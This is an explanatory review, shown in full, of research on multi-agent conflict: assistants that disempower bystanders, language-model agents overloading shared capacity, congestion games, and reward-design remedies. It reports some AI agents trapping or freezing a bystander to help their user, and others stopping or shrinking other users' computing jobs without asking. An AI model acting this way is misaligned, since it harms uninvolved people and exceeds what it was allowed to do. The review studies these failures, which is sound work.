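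These layouts are only partly random. The program starts the user in a cell with few free neighbours and puts boxes next to it, so that the user needs help. It keeps the other boxes off the bystander's route and discards any layout in which the bystander can't reach its goal. Every layout therefore gives the assistant boxes to deal with and the bystander access to a goal that it could lose. This is a sensible way to look for harm, but the percentages don't apply to shared spaces in general. They are also percentages of layouts, so a slight loss of influence may count as much as a complete one.

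More capable assistants didn't always harm the bystander more often, probably because extra abilities also provide harmless ways to help. Experiments in the first version of the paper also suggest this. When Yang and colleagues let the assistant push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much. An assistant that can only push may also be unable to undo a mistake.

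The choice of objective mattered most when the assistant was highly capable. An assistant with few useful moves will probably make the same ones under either objective, but when it has many, the objective determines which ones it learns to use.

The bystander in these experiments does not learn while the assistant trains. Both the bystander and the user follow a fixed route-planning rule. (In the first version, they instead learned their policies alongside a randomly moving assistant and then stopped learning, much as H does in Harris and Suo's procedure.) A person who had watched the assistant for a while might leave a hallway before a box blocked it. Letting the bystander learn after the assistant has finished training would show how much of the harm remains.

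### Four ways to lose influence

Yang and colleagues identify four ways the bystander is harmed. In the simplest, the assistant stands on the bystander's goal. This is direct interaction because the assistant physically blocks the bystander, and the harm would stop if agents could share a cell.

The assistant can also build a bottleneck out of boxes. In one layout from the first version, it pushes a box to the right and shuts the bystander in a hallway. This gives the user more room, but the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone. The assistant never pulls the box back. As with the key, it could have avoided the harm while giving up almost nothing, but its objective gave it no reason to.

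Moving a box counts as indirect by the convention adopted earlier. In a separate layout, an assistant with no body, which can't stand in anyone's way, still disempowered the bystander, so bodily contact isn't necessary. But the bystander still runs into a physical barrier that the assistant put there, which is very different from a setting where agents pass through each other and can't rearrange the world.

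The closest case to harm without any interaction is when the assistant attends to the user and never frees a bystander who is already trapped. This can count as disempowerment only because the assistant is compared with a reference policy that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees the bystander. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained assistant would have done no harm.

The right baseline depends on what the assistant owes the bystander. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe two others from research on side effects: the world's initial state and the state that would follow if the agent did nothing. Either would distinguish harming the bystander from failing to help. Comparison with a random assistant can also understate harm, because a random assistant may trap bystanders by accident and so make a harmful trained assistant look acceptable. Recalculating the rates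 with a motionless assistant as the baseline would be useful.

The last mechanism is the most aggressive. In the first version's example, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the user's empowerment. It froze the bystander more often as training went on, and more freezing was associated with more empowerment for the user and less for the bystander.

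Presumably the assistant learns to freeze the bystander because a frozen bystander can't wander into the user's path. If so, freezing is close to an act aimed at a rival, since the user benefits from the bystander's inability to move. It resembles using the tagging beam in Gathering, except that the assistant acts for the user's benefit rather than its own. One could test this explanation by letting the user walk through the bystander. If the assistant then no longer learned to freeze the bystander, the reason for freezing was to prevent obstruction.

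### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this *joint objective* on 110 layouts. The walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same, and only the locations of the goals and a key changed. Each person needed the key before entering a goal.

The assistant trained for the user alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 goal placements. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from pushing the box there. This result is less impressive than it looks. The assistant couldn't see the goals, and moving them made little difference to its task, so the trial is closer to testing one floor plan 110 times than to testing 110 different environments.

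With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in about half of the 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the others. (The first version's main text gives the share with an increase as 52%, but the counts in its appendix, 51 of 106, make it 48%.) The rise was small, about 2% above the level with a random assistant. In the other 55 layouts, the average was 0.6% below that level, a difference that could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues still label these 55 as disempowered because their rule for this trial counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment that comes with a rise in the user's.

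Across the 106 layouts, the bystander's reward was significantly higher than with the assistant that served the user alone, but the user's was significantly lower. In the one layout that Yang and colleagues examined more closely, both people still did better than with an assistant acting at random.

This loss to the user seems to conflict with the hallway example, where the assistant could have spared the bystander without making the user worse off. But the joint objective rewards the assistant for helping the bystander, not just sparing them, and it rewards this as much as helping the user. The assistant may therefore spend some of its 50 steps on the bystander when it could have been helping the user. An objective that counted only the bystander's losses would require less of the assistant.

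An equal-weight sum still allows harm, because the assistant can take 1 bit of influence from the bystander if that gives the user slightly more than 1 bit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes adding up people's power so that gains for the less powerful count for more. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which Yang and colleagues expect to become difficult when there are many bystanders.

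## What happens when agents compete for limited capacity without seeing each other?

Agents can get in each other's way just by sharing a charging station, a road or a server. They may know nothing about each other except how many others turned up last time or how long the queue was. Unlike a stock of fish, capacity doesn't run down with use, so the outcome depends on whether each agent can guess what the others are about to do.

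### The access game

In the simplest model, N agents share a resource that has room for C of them. In each round, every agent either tries to use it or holds back, without knowing what the others will do. If more than C agents try, the resource overloads. Afterwards, each agent sees only how many tried. Economists call one version the El Farol bar problem, after a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too full.

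Suppose seven agents share two places and each tries with probability 2/7. On average exactly two agents try, but the number varies from round to round:

P(overload) = 1 − P(0 try) − P(1 tries) − P(2 try) ≈ 1 − 0.09 − 0.27 − 0.32 = 0.32

The resource therefore overloads in about 32% of rounds, and in another 36% at least one place stays empty. If each agent tried with probability 1/7 instead, overload would fall to about 7%, but at least half the capacity would go unused. The agents could avoid both problems with a rota.

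The agents have conflicting interests, since five of the seven must go without a place in every round. But the overload doesn't help any agent trying to get a place. It comes from a failure to coordinate, and would occur even if all seven agents were willing to take turns.

Agents that learn by reinforcement often coordinate their use of limited capacity without a rota. *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited* predicts that these agents eventually divide into those who always go to the bar and those who almost never do. *The minority game* (2007) cites a proof of a similar result for games in which players decide whether to enter a market of limited size. Under a standard learning rule, each player ends up always entering or always staying out, provided the capacity isn't a whole number. The number of entrants then fits the capacity, but the same players miss out every time.

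The outcome also depends on how much the agents explore. In *Optimal coordination of resources* (2023), the agents used Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value. With a moderate amount of random exploration, they settled on different policies, and demand stayed close to capacity. They got stuck in repeating patterns when they explored too little, and when they explored somewhat too much, they did worse than if they had all chosen at random.

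### Seven small language models

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models play the access game. Each model reads a row of digits, which are the numbers of agents that tried in recent rounds, and predicts the next digit. A program outside the model then adds up the probabilities of all the digits from 0 to C. The total, L, is the model's forecast of the chance that there will be room. The agent tries with probability

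p · L + (1 − p) · (1 − L)

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that Johnson calls the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 is a *follower*, which tries when its model forecasts room. An agent with p = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Identical agents each try with probability C/N.
2. Identical agents adjust their dispositions in response to rewards.
3. Agents with different language models all follow their forecasts.
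4. Agents with different models also adjust their dispositions.
5. The agents at level 4 can also form groups with others of similar disposition.

The first two levels can be worked out on paper. Johnson simulated the other three with 20 random seeds of 500 rounds each, for every capacity from 1 to 6.

When C/N was below about 0.5, agents at the first level overloaded the resource least often and those at the second level most often. Diversity and learning made overload more common. Above 0.5 the order reversed, and agents at the two highest levels almost never overloaded the resource. The order also reversed near 0.5 with 11 and 15 agents. With 15 agents, grouping lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points when there were 6 places and raised it by 8.9 points when there were 10.

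Johnson attributes the threshold to group size. The seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent left over. If one group tries while the other holds back, three or four agents turn up, which is too many for two places but not for four. This suggests the threshold is near a half because the population splits into halves. A population that split five to two would probably have a different threshold. Johnson started the main runs with dispositions spaced evenly from 0 to 1, which makes an even split likely. However, the crossover also appeared with random starting dispositions.

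#### What counts as winning

When there was only one place, followers won 84.2% of the time, even though the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Under Johnson's scoring rule, an agent wins a round either by trying when there is room or by holding back when there isn't. Only 8.5% of rounds had room, so at least about 90% of the followers' wins came from holding back when the resource was overloaded. Nobody got the place in those rounds, so the followers weren't taking it from anyone.

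The scoring rule may also contribute to the threshold. With seven agents and two places, if two try, both win. If a third also tries, the resource overloads and the four that held back win. In general, at most C agents can win without an overload and at most N − C − 1 with one, so the group can win more often by overloading whenever C is below (N − 1)/2, which is also close to half of N. This can't explain the third level, where nothing adapts. But at low capacity, agents that learn from this score have no clear reason to prevent overload. If all seven played the symmetric Nash equilibrium for two places, each would try about 34% of the time, and the resource would overload in about 45% of rounds instead of 32%.

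The good results above the threshold also call for some caution. Johnson notes that at the fifth level, only three or four agents tried on average even when there was room for more, so with six places, two or three would be empty. Agents at the first level try more often as capacity grows, so they keep overloading about a third of the time.

The experiment also involved less learning than the title suggests. Johnson never changed the language models' weights. The "reinforcement learning" consisted of small random adjustments to one number, p, and the rule for forming groups was part of the program. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves. The experiment shows a failure to coordinate in agents that could barely learn, which seems a weak basis for Johnson's advice that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should all run identical cheap software. That software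 would also need the right probability, 2/7.

#### Larger models

Models that can reason about the game don't necessarily do better. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) told larger language models how many players and places there were. With four players and two places, a group including GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same three companies overloaded it in 53.8%, and random choice would overload it in 31.25%.

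Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning leads the models to act alike. They admit that the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities they gave the agents, so model size may not be the cause. Personality had a large effect. With three players and one place, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, while agents told to be cautious did so in 25%, about the same as chance. The models received the recent results but had no training on the game.

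### When a better route for one is worse for all

When demand exceeds a road's capacity, everyone slows down but no one is shut out. This can create a real conflict of interest. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) studied one such conflict among reinforcement learners in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*. A hundred Q-learners repeatedly chose among three routes and could observe each other only through their own travel times.

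Two of the routes each combine a wide road, which always takes 1 unit of time, with a narrow road, which takes a time equal to the fraction of all agents using it. The third is a shortcut that uses only the two narrow roads. If half the agents take each ordinary route, every trip takes 1.5 units. The first agent to try the shortcut needs only about 1 unit, so others have a reason to follow. Once everyone takes it, every trip takes 2 units, and no agent can shorten its trip by switching back.

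Taking the shortcut is like taking the last apple in a patch, because the agent gains less than the group loses. In some runs, the Q-learners settled at the bad equilibrium. In others, they cycled, and travel costs repeatedly fell suddenly towards 1.5, then rose slowly as agents rediscovered the shortcut. Average costs were lowest when agents learned quickly from their own trips. When they also learned quickly about the routes they hadn't taken, the cycles disappeared and the group did worse.

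The agents' interests conflicted even over how fast to learn. The group did best when all agents had a learning rate of about 0.6, but a single agent could then gain by lowering its own to about 0.01. If each agent had been built by a different designer, no common learning rate would have been stable.

The conflict may be small on real road networks. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt. When 40% of the vehicles became self-driving cars trained only to minimise their own travel times, the other vehicles' trips took 1.7% longer. The simulated human drivers could no longer change their habits once the cars started learning, so the figure leaves out any adjustment real drivers would make.

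### Warned away from the empty road

Agents can share capacity poorly even when their self-interest doesn't conflict with the group's. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 copies of the language model GPT-5.4 mini a choice between two identical roads. A road's travel time is 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on it. An equal split gives everyone a 60-minute trip and is both the best result for the group and a Nash equilibrium. Each agent saw its own recent trips and, in three of the four versions of the experiment, a message sent to all agents. The table shows the median travel time over ten runs of 60 rounds.

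| Daily message to all agents | Travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The name of that road, with a warning | 95 |

The one-sentence warning was that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. Nearly all the agents therefore stayed on the crowded road. With 47 agents on that road and 3 on the other, the trips took about 95 and 25 minutes, respectively. Any one agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip to about 26 minutes by switching while the others stayed. Almost none did, even when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 rounds.

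This is an odd failure to coordinate, because slightly more selfish agents would have avoided it. On Harris and Suo's grid, H lost reward because it couldn't predict A. Judging by the reasons they gave, these agents did try to predict each other, but they all made the same prediction, and it became false when they all acted on it.

Travel time fell when only some of the agents got the warning. In groups of 20, it was 71 minutes when everyone saw only yesterday's times, 65 when five agents got the warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. A few agents that avoided the recommended road balanced the many inclined to take it.

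Nobody trained the agents on this game, so the experiment doesn't show what they would learn from thousands of rounds of reward. However, Ezaki and colleagues simulated simple learners that tended to choose whichever road had been faster. When these learned only from their own trips, they stayed close to an even split. When they also received a report of both roads' times, sharing the same information made them switch back and forth between the roads together, with a typical split of about 94 to 6.

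The result also depends on the model. Under the warning, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also shifted towards avoiding the recommended road, but their travel times rose by only about 3 and 5 minutes. When GPT-5.4 mini was allowed to reason before answering, its travel time under the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. Yet a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Every prompt asked the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this kind of second-guessing.

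Groups of 20 people stayed near an even split and averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, which probably helped. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80. The people benefited from the agents' failure to coordinate, although neither group had a goal that concerned the other.

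### Idle servers

In a second experiment, the same researchers found that agents left capacity idle even though they needed it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes 16 language-model agents that each had to finish one job before a deadline by sending it to server A or server B. Server A was down at first and then recovered, but the status report that all the agents read was two rounds out of date and still listed A as unavailable.

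The agents first had to discover that A had recovered. In one test, they never chose A in 1,152 decisions when the instructions didn't mention that it might recover. Adding a 69-word explanation of how A's capacity could change raised the share of agents trying it to as much as 99%, depending on the model and the layout of the report.

With most models, too many agents chose a server once they learned it had recovered. In the main comparison, nine agents had one round left. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, and the agents received a record showing that A was working again. Four of the five models sent nearly every job to A, so six jobs finished, three failed, and both of B's places went unused. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and completed even fewer jobs.

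If the other eight agents all chose A, the ninth had a two in three chance of success at A but was certain to succeed at B. So here too, an agent could have helped both itself and the group by choosing B. The agents didn't know how many others were competing, but telling two of the models that nine agents remained didn't solve the problem.

The agents had received identical prompts, so only chance could lead them to choose differently. If each had chosen A with a probability of 0.74, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs when the agents had different numbers, compared with 6 when they had none. When all nine had the same number, the average fell to about 5.1, because whole groups sometimes moved to B together. Gemini also did much better with different numbers,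 but Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored them and always chose A.

This seems hard to describe as competition. The agents wanted the same thing, but there was nearly enough for all of them, and most of their losses came from failing to spread out. With only six jobs left, or one more round to go, they lost nothing by sending everything to A. None of the models had been trained on the task, so trained agents might well learn to divide themselves between the servers, as the El Farol learners do.

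### One agent for each user

Many people now send their own agents to work with the same calendar, budget or code. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) asked what is lost when each user has a separate agent. They compared one *coordinator* that served every user with two teams that had one agent per user: a *silent team*, whose agents couldn't message each other, and a team whose agents could.

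In one setting, 4 to 16 agents acting as researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Paliskara and colleagues scored each arrangement by the value of the jobs completed, as a percentage of the best possible plan. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64%, the team with messages 30%, and the silent team 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams didn't fail because everyone rushed for the budget.

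Unlike a team, the coordinator has access to all the requests and serves all the users. The gap could therefore come from poor communication, from goals the agents don't share, or from both. The remedies that worked help distinguish these explanations.

Poor communication explains much of the gap in a setting where agents arranged a group meal or trip. One user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent this request, but had the message in view in only 47–67% of cases when it committed. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages made 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 45.5% when the researchers just reran them. The users' goals hadn't changed, so this improvement came from communication alone.

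The lack of a common goal mattered more when four agents each wanted to merge a software fix before a deadline. With Opus 5, they achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. They could comment on each other's work, but they rarely put the most valuable fixes first. Once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, the team reached about 97%, even without a leader. Each agent still had its own user, so the earlier shortfall came from lacking a shared view of whose work should come first.

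Neither explanation fully accounts for the results in a third setting, a fully booked clinic where agents tried to find urgent appointments. Opus 5 teams resolved 81% of cases when they couldn't send messages and 69.5% when they could. (Teams without messages could still leave notes in patients' files.) Firmer instructions about booking urgent patients the same day, and about acting on what other callers said, raised the team with messages to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Many of the original failures seem to have happened because agents were too reluctant to move routine appointments. More instructions might have helped the coordinator too.

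This is mostly failed coordination between agents with partly opposed interests, and the agents learned none of it by reinforcement during the experiment. They came closer to rivalry over the computing budget. Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. But runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. Some of these agents may have been making room for more valuable work instead of attacking a rival, and we can't determine which from the group score.

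## Which changes to the agents' objectives reduce the conflict?

If changing only the agents' rewards stops them from getting in each other's way, the old rewards were at least part of the cause. Harris and Suo tried a simple version of this test by giving A the human's own goals in some of their draws. Doing so in one draw in five was enough to bring the POWER correlation α to about zero. Other researchers have changed what agents are rewarded for, what they guard against, or how they learn.

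### Rewarding agents for what they add

Suppose two agents can each go to one of two tokens, worth 1 and 0.4. If both choose the same token, they split it equally. Two selfish agents both go to the first token and get 0.5 each. Neither will switch, because the other token is worth only 0.4. Their total is 1, although they could have collected 1.4.

A *difference reward* gives each agent the group's total minus what the total would have been without that agent:

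Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here z stands for what all the agents did, z₋ᵢ for the same events with agent i removed, and G for the group's total. When both agents are at the first token, each has a difference reward of 1 − 1 = 0, because the other would have collected the token anyway. An agent that moves to the second token gets 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. One of them therefore moves, and the total rises to 1.4. (If both moved at once, they would leave the better token behind, so they still have to sort out who goes where.)

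The method works because agent i can't affect the second term, so anything it does to raise its own reward raises the group's total by the same amount. The difference reward also equals what an agent collects minus what the others lose because of it. An agent sharing the first token collects 0.5 but reduces the other agent's reward by 0.5, so its difference reward is zero.

Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, tested difference rewards in a gridworld that served as a simplified model of rovers collecting rocks on Mars. They note that these rewards resemble tolls in economics, and report that earlier research using the same approach avoided Braess's paradox, the shortcut problem that Carissimo and colleagues' Q-learners faced.

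In a small example, two agents on a row of six squares can each move two steps. The first agent is one step from a token worth 10 and two steps from a token worth 5. The second can reach only the 10, in two steps. If the first agent is selfish, it takes the 10 and leaves the second with nothing. Under difference rewards, which credit an agent only with what it adds to the group's total, taking the 10 earns the first agent nothing because the second would have collected it, while taking the 5 earns 5. The group's total rises from 10 to 15, but the first agent now collects 5 instead of 10, so the two agents had a real conflict of interest.

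### Forty rovers and one good corner

In the main experiment, 40 agents had 20 steps to collect tokens on a 20 × 20 grid. The best tokens were in one corner, with a second cluster near the centre, where the agents started. A collected token disappeared until the next episode. Agents could share a square, so they couldn't block each other and affected each other only by taking tokens.

The agents that learned only from their own tokens all headed for the good corner and did worse than agents that moved at random. Tumer and Agogino write that the learning agents "competed, rather than cooperated". This behavior is closest to learned overuse, since no agent gained from another's losses.

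The agents did very well with difference rewards. A variant that compares an agent's action with an average action, instead of with the agent's absence, brought them close to the best possible performance. The grid and the tokens were the same in each case, so the selfish rewards caused the crowding.

The harm from selfish rewards depends on the environment and the number of agents. Selfish agents did better when moderately good tokens surrounded the best ones, because agents that missed the best tokens still found useful ones nearby. In an earlier version of the research, *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert found that a few selfish agents got acceptable results, but that performance fell quickly as more joined.

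### Why a common goal may not be enough

Tumer and Agogino also gave every agent the group's total as its reward. This *team reward* leaves no conflict, since all the agents have the same objective. But the 40 agents learned slowly and did only slightly better than the selfish ones, and a group of 100 on a larger grid had even more difficulty learning.

A team reward is a noisy measure of what any one agent did. If the agents' collections vary independently and by similar amounts, an agent's own behaviour accounts for about 1/40 of the variance in the reward with 40 agents, and 1/100 with 100. A difference reward subtracts most of that noise. The noise is a third explanation for a poor group result, besides competition and failure to coordinate, and someone who saw only the group's total could easily mistake it for either.

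Moghaddasi (2026) isolated this second benefit in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* by training teams of eight simulated firefighting units that all had the same goal. The burn score, which measures how long the map burned, was 26.6% with a team reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. There was no conflict to remove, so the improvement must have come from the clearer signal.

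That signal was available because the simulator could replay a step of the fire with the same random events but without one unit's work. When a neural network estimated each unit's contribution instead, the team did no better than it did with the team reward. The estimates were 9 to 42 times too large.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to pairs of language models. The researchers rewarded the first model for how much its reasoning improved the second model's answer, compared with the second model working alone. In their main comparison, this raised accuracy on one mathematics test by 1 to 2.2 percentage points compared with a team reward. Results on other tests were mixed, and one pair's score on a competition test fell from 57.5% to 45%.

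### Would it work on Harris and Suo's grid?

We can also apply difference rewards to Harris and Suo's short-sighted agents, H and A. Suppose each agent has two options and only A's reward changes. A's difference reward is the sum of the two agents' rewards minus a baseline that A can't affect, so A picks the joint state with the highest sum.

H's average reward rises from 37/60 to 44/60, while A's own reward falls from 40/60 to 37/60. H would get 40/60 if A had only one option, so A's second option now benefits H instead of hurting it, and their valuations of that option are no longer opposed.

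This result also shows that a remedy can work without revealing the whole cause of a conflict. The earlier calculation traced H's loss to its inability to predict A, yet the conflict ends here even though H predicts A no better. The conflict required both poor prediction and A's indifference to H, so removing either one ends it. This remedy leaves A worse off. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), the user was similarly worse off when the assistant's objective also included the bystander's empowerment.

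### Guarding against another agent's hold

Difference rewards change what an agent does to others. *Power regularisation*, which Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, instead changes how much an agent exposes itself to them. The power of agent j over agent i, in this sense, is

(i's expected return if j follows its usual policy) − (i's expected return if j takes the action worst for i for one step, then returns to its policy)

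Each agent maximises its ordinary return minus λ times the total power that others have over it across all the states it passes through. The number λ sets how much reward the agent will give up for safety. Power here is different from Harris and Suo's POWER, which measures how well an agent can expect to do.

In one of Li and Dennis's examples, an agent can choose X, which pays 3, or Y, which pays 2. Another agent can reduce the payoff from X to 0 but can't affect the payoff from Y. If λ is the weight given to this exposure, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so the agent should choose Y when λ is above 1/3. Li and Dennis prove that for any λ there is an equilibrium in which every agent achieves its best balance between reward and exposure.

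One of two training methods makes the partner misbehave with probability λ on each step. The other calculates the partner's power on each step and subtracts it from the reward, which requires a simulator that can go back and try a different action.

The main test was a cooking game in which two agents make soup for a shared reward. They can make nine soups if one uses a nearby shared pot, where the other can ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If each uses its own, more distant pot, they make eight. Training the agents with the second method at λ = 0.25 reduced the reward by about 10% and their average power over each other by about 60%. The first method did nearly as well.

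The methods differed more when a wrong ingredient caused an explosion that took away 100,000 points and λ was only 0.0001. With the calculated penalty, the agents learned to avoid the danger, again giving up about 10% of the reward. They didn't reliably learn this from random misbehaviour, because a partner that misbehaves on one step in 10,000 provides few examples to learn from.

All of these experiments used agents with the same reward, so they show that agents can become less vulnerable to each other, not that rivals become less competitive. With unrelated goals, the penalty might increase the conflict. On Harris and Suo's grid, A has some power over a short-sighted H when A has two options, and none when it has one. If H kept its policy and penalized this power with weight λ = 0.25, A's second option would leave H worse off by about 0.09 instead of 0.05, giving H more reason to want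 A confined.

The definition also covers only one bad step at a time. In Harris and Suo's maze, A could trap H from two steps away, but a single hostile move from there might do H almost no harm. Li and Dennis leave deviations longer than one step to future research.

### Leaving the rewards alone

*In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) describes Emergent Trust Learning, which keeps each agent's individual reward and adds a "trust" level between −1 and 1 that affects how the agent acts. Trust rises after outcomes that are good for the agent, falls after harmful or unfair ones, and drifts back towards its long-run average. An agent explores more when its trust is unstable, and relies on what it has learned when its trust is high and the situation looks safe.

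Agents in the resource world harvest tiles that then yield little or nothing for a while. Over 30 runs, agents with trust clashed over tiles less often than the same learners without it, had fewer tiles out of use, and left more resources at the end of each episode.

These results are less conclusive than they look, because agents that simply harvested less would improve all three measures. Chen and colleagues say that the agents' individual returns stayed competitive, but they don't plot those returns for this environment.

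The second environment has a clearer measure of success. A platform carries four units of food down a tower with one agent on each of four floors. Each agent can take up to two units, so an agent at the top can starve one at the bottom without ever meeting it. All four survive if each takes one unit. The agents change floors at random after every round. Agents with trust succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, while agents trained with two standard learning methods never cooperated stably.

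The success rate was high from the start, so the starting settings may partly explain it. Chen and colleagues ran a better test by forcing every agent to be greedy for 200 episodes. The agents then recovered, and their success rate passed 90% after about 3,000 episodes.

If these agents do as well for themselves as they would without trust, some of the original conflict came from poor learning rather than their incentives. But the method also changes the agents' aims somewhat, because the designer chooses what counts as a good outcome. One suggested signal is how much of the shared resource remains nearby. An agent that becomes more restrained when this signal is low is no longer guided only by its own reward.

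### Learning what everyone should do

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) also keeps the rewards the same but changes which outcomes an agent learns from. It is based on the economist John Roemer's idea that each player should take the action it would want everyone to take.

Where an ordinary Q-learner estimates the value of its own actions, a Kant-Q agent estimates how good it is when *everyone* takes action a in state s. After each step, it observes its own reward r, the next state s′, and whether all the agents took the same action. If they did, it updates its estimate:

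Q(s, all a) ← (1 − w) · Q(s, all a) + w · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, all a′)]

The weight w shrinks as the agent gathers experience. The agent learns nothing from a step in which the actions differed, so it never learns that it could gain by taking more while the others hold back. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, Kant-Q agents learned always to cooperate, while ordinary Q-learners learned always to betray.

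Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested a fishery in which agents have no bodies and only choose how much to catch. A full lake holds 20 tons per agent, and whatever remains after each month's fishing doubles, up to that limit. If everyone takes 10 tons a month, the lake is full again every time. The table gives each agent's average catch over a year:

| Learning method | 5 agents (tons) | 200 agents (tons) |
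|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 120 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 50 | 20 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 20 | 20 |
| Q-learning with a team reward | 113 | 20 |

The ordinary Q-learners each requested more than 45 tons in the first month and emptied the lake, so they overused a stock without any direct interaction. The team reward worked fairly well for 5 agents, though they divided the fish unequally. It failed for 200 agents, which resembles what happened to the NASA team's large groups. (For both group sizes, the table shows the setting that worked better with 5 agents.)

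Kant-Q succeeded only with *shared exploration*, in which all the agents use the same random seed and so try the same action at the same time. Without it, they almost never try the same new action together. Each agent explored half the time and had eight possible catches, so at each of the million training steps, the chance that all five agents would try a given catch that none of them currently preferred was (1/16)⁵, or about one in a million.

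With a shared seed, though, the group behaves during training like a single agent with many bodies. The perfect score for 200 agents shows that such a group can find the best common catch, but not that agents with separate interests would settle on it.

Even identical agents sometimes need to act differently. In the example with tokens worth 1 and 0.4, each agent gets 0.5 if both choose the first and 0.2 if both choose the second. Kant-Q would send both to the first token, for a total of 1, whereas difference rewards achieve 1.4. Kant-Q also wouldn't help seven agents sharing two places, since they do badly whether they all try for a place or all hold back. It suits a fishery because the agents there can all do well by holding back equally.

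### Agents with different owners

The four methods make very different demands:

| Method | What it needs | If one agent doesn't take part |
|---|---|---|
| Difference rewards | Someone who sets every reward and can work out the total without each agent | That agent still heads for the best tokens |
| Power regularisation | A prediction of the others' policies and, for the better method, a resettable simulator | The others can still protect themselves |
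| Emergent Trust Learning | Local signs of how things are going | Untested for shared resources |
| Kant-Q | Identical choices and situations, the same algorithm and, in practice, a shared random seed | The others never learn about actions that agent avoids |

Kant-Q is unsuitable for agents from different developers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues largely acknowledge. If one agent always takes the selfish action, the others get no updates about the cooperative action. Their behavior then depends partly on their random starting estimates, and they neither detect the selfish agent nor respond to it.

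In their original form, difference rewards need central control. Tumer and colleagues point out that the system's designer controls each agent's entire "psychology" and so doesn't need auctions or other ways to make agents honest. If the agents had separate owners, honesty would be a problem again, since each owner could exaggerate how much the others harm it.

But a charge can create the same incentive while leaving the users as selfish as before. Whoever runs a road or a server could bill each user for the delay it causes the others. In the token example, an agent that shares the better token would pay 0.5, all it collected there, so it would do better to move. The operator would have to measure the delays itself rather than rely on the users' reports.

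Owners could also agree to share rewards. Willis and colleagues describe a contract in which agents commit in advance to exchange a fixed share of their rewards, and owners could use the researchers' self-interest level to work out how much they could keep. But owners would need a way to check what each agent earned, and an owner who refused to sign could benefit from everyone else's restraint.

Emergent Trust Learning is the easiest method for one owner to adopt alone, because it requires neither communication nor knowledge of the other agents' goals. Chen and colleagues tested it against selfish opponents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where it lost some early rounds and then stopped cooperating. That defence works less well in an open orchard or fishery, where an agent that stops holding back also depletes the resource for the agents still showing restraint. Charges seem the most promising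 option where somebody controls access to the resource. Where nobody does, trust learning is worth trying, but it first needs a test with one greedy agent added to a group that has learned restraint.

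## Do these results show that AI systems would compete with people by default?

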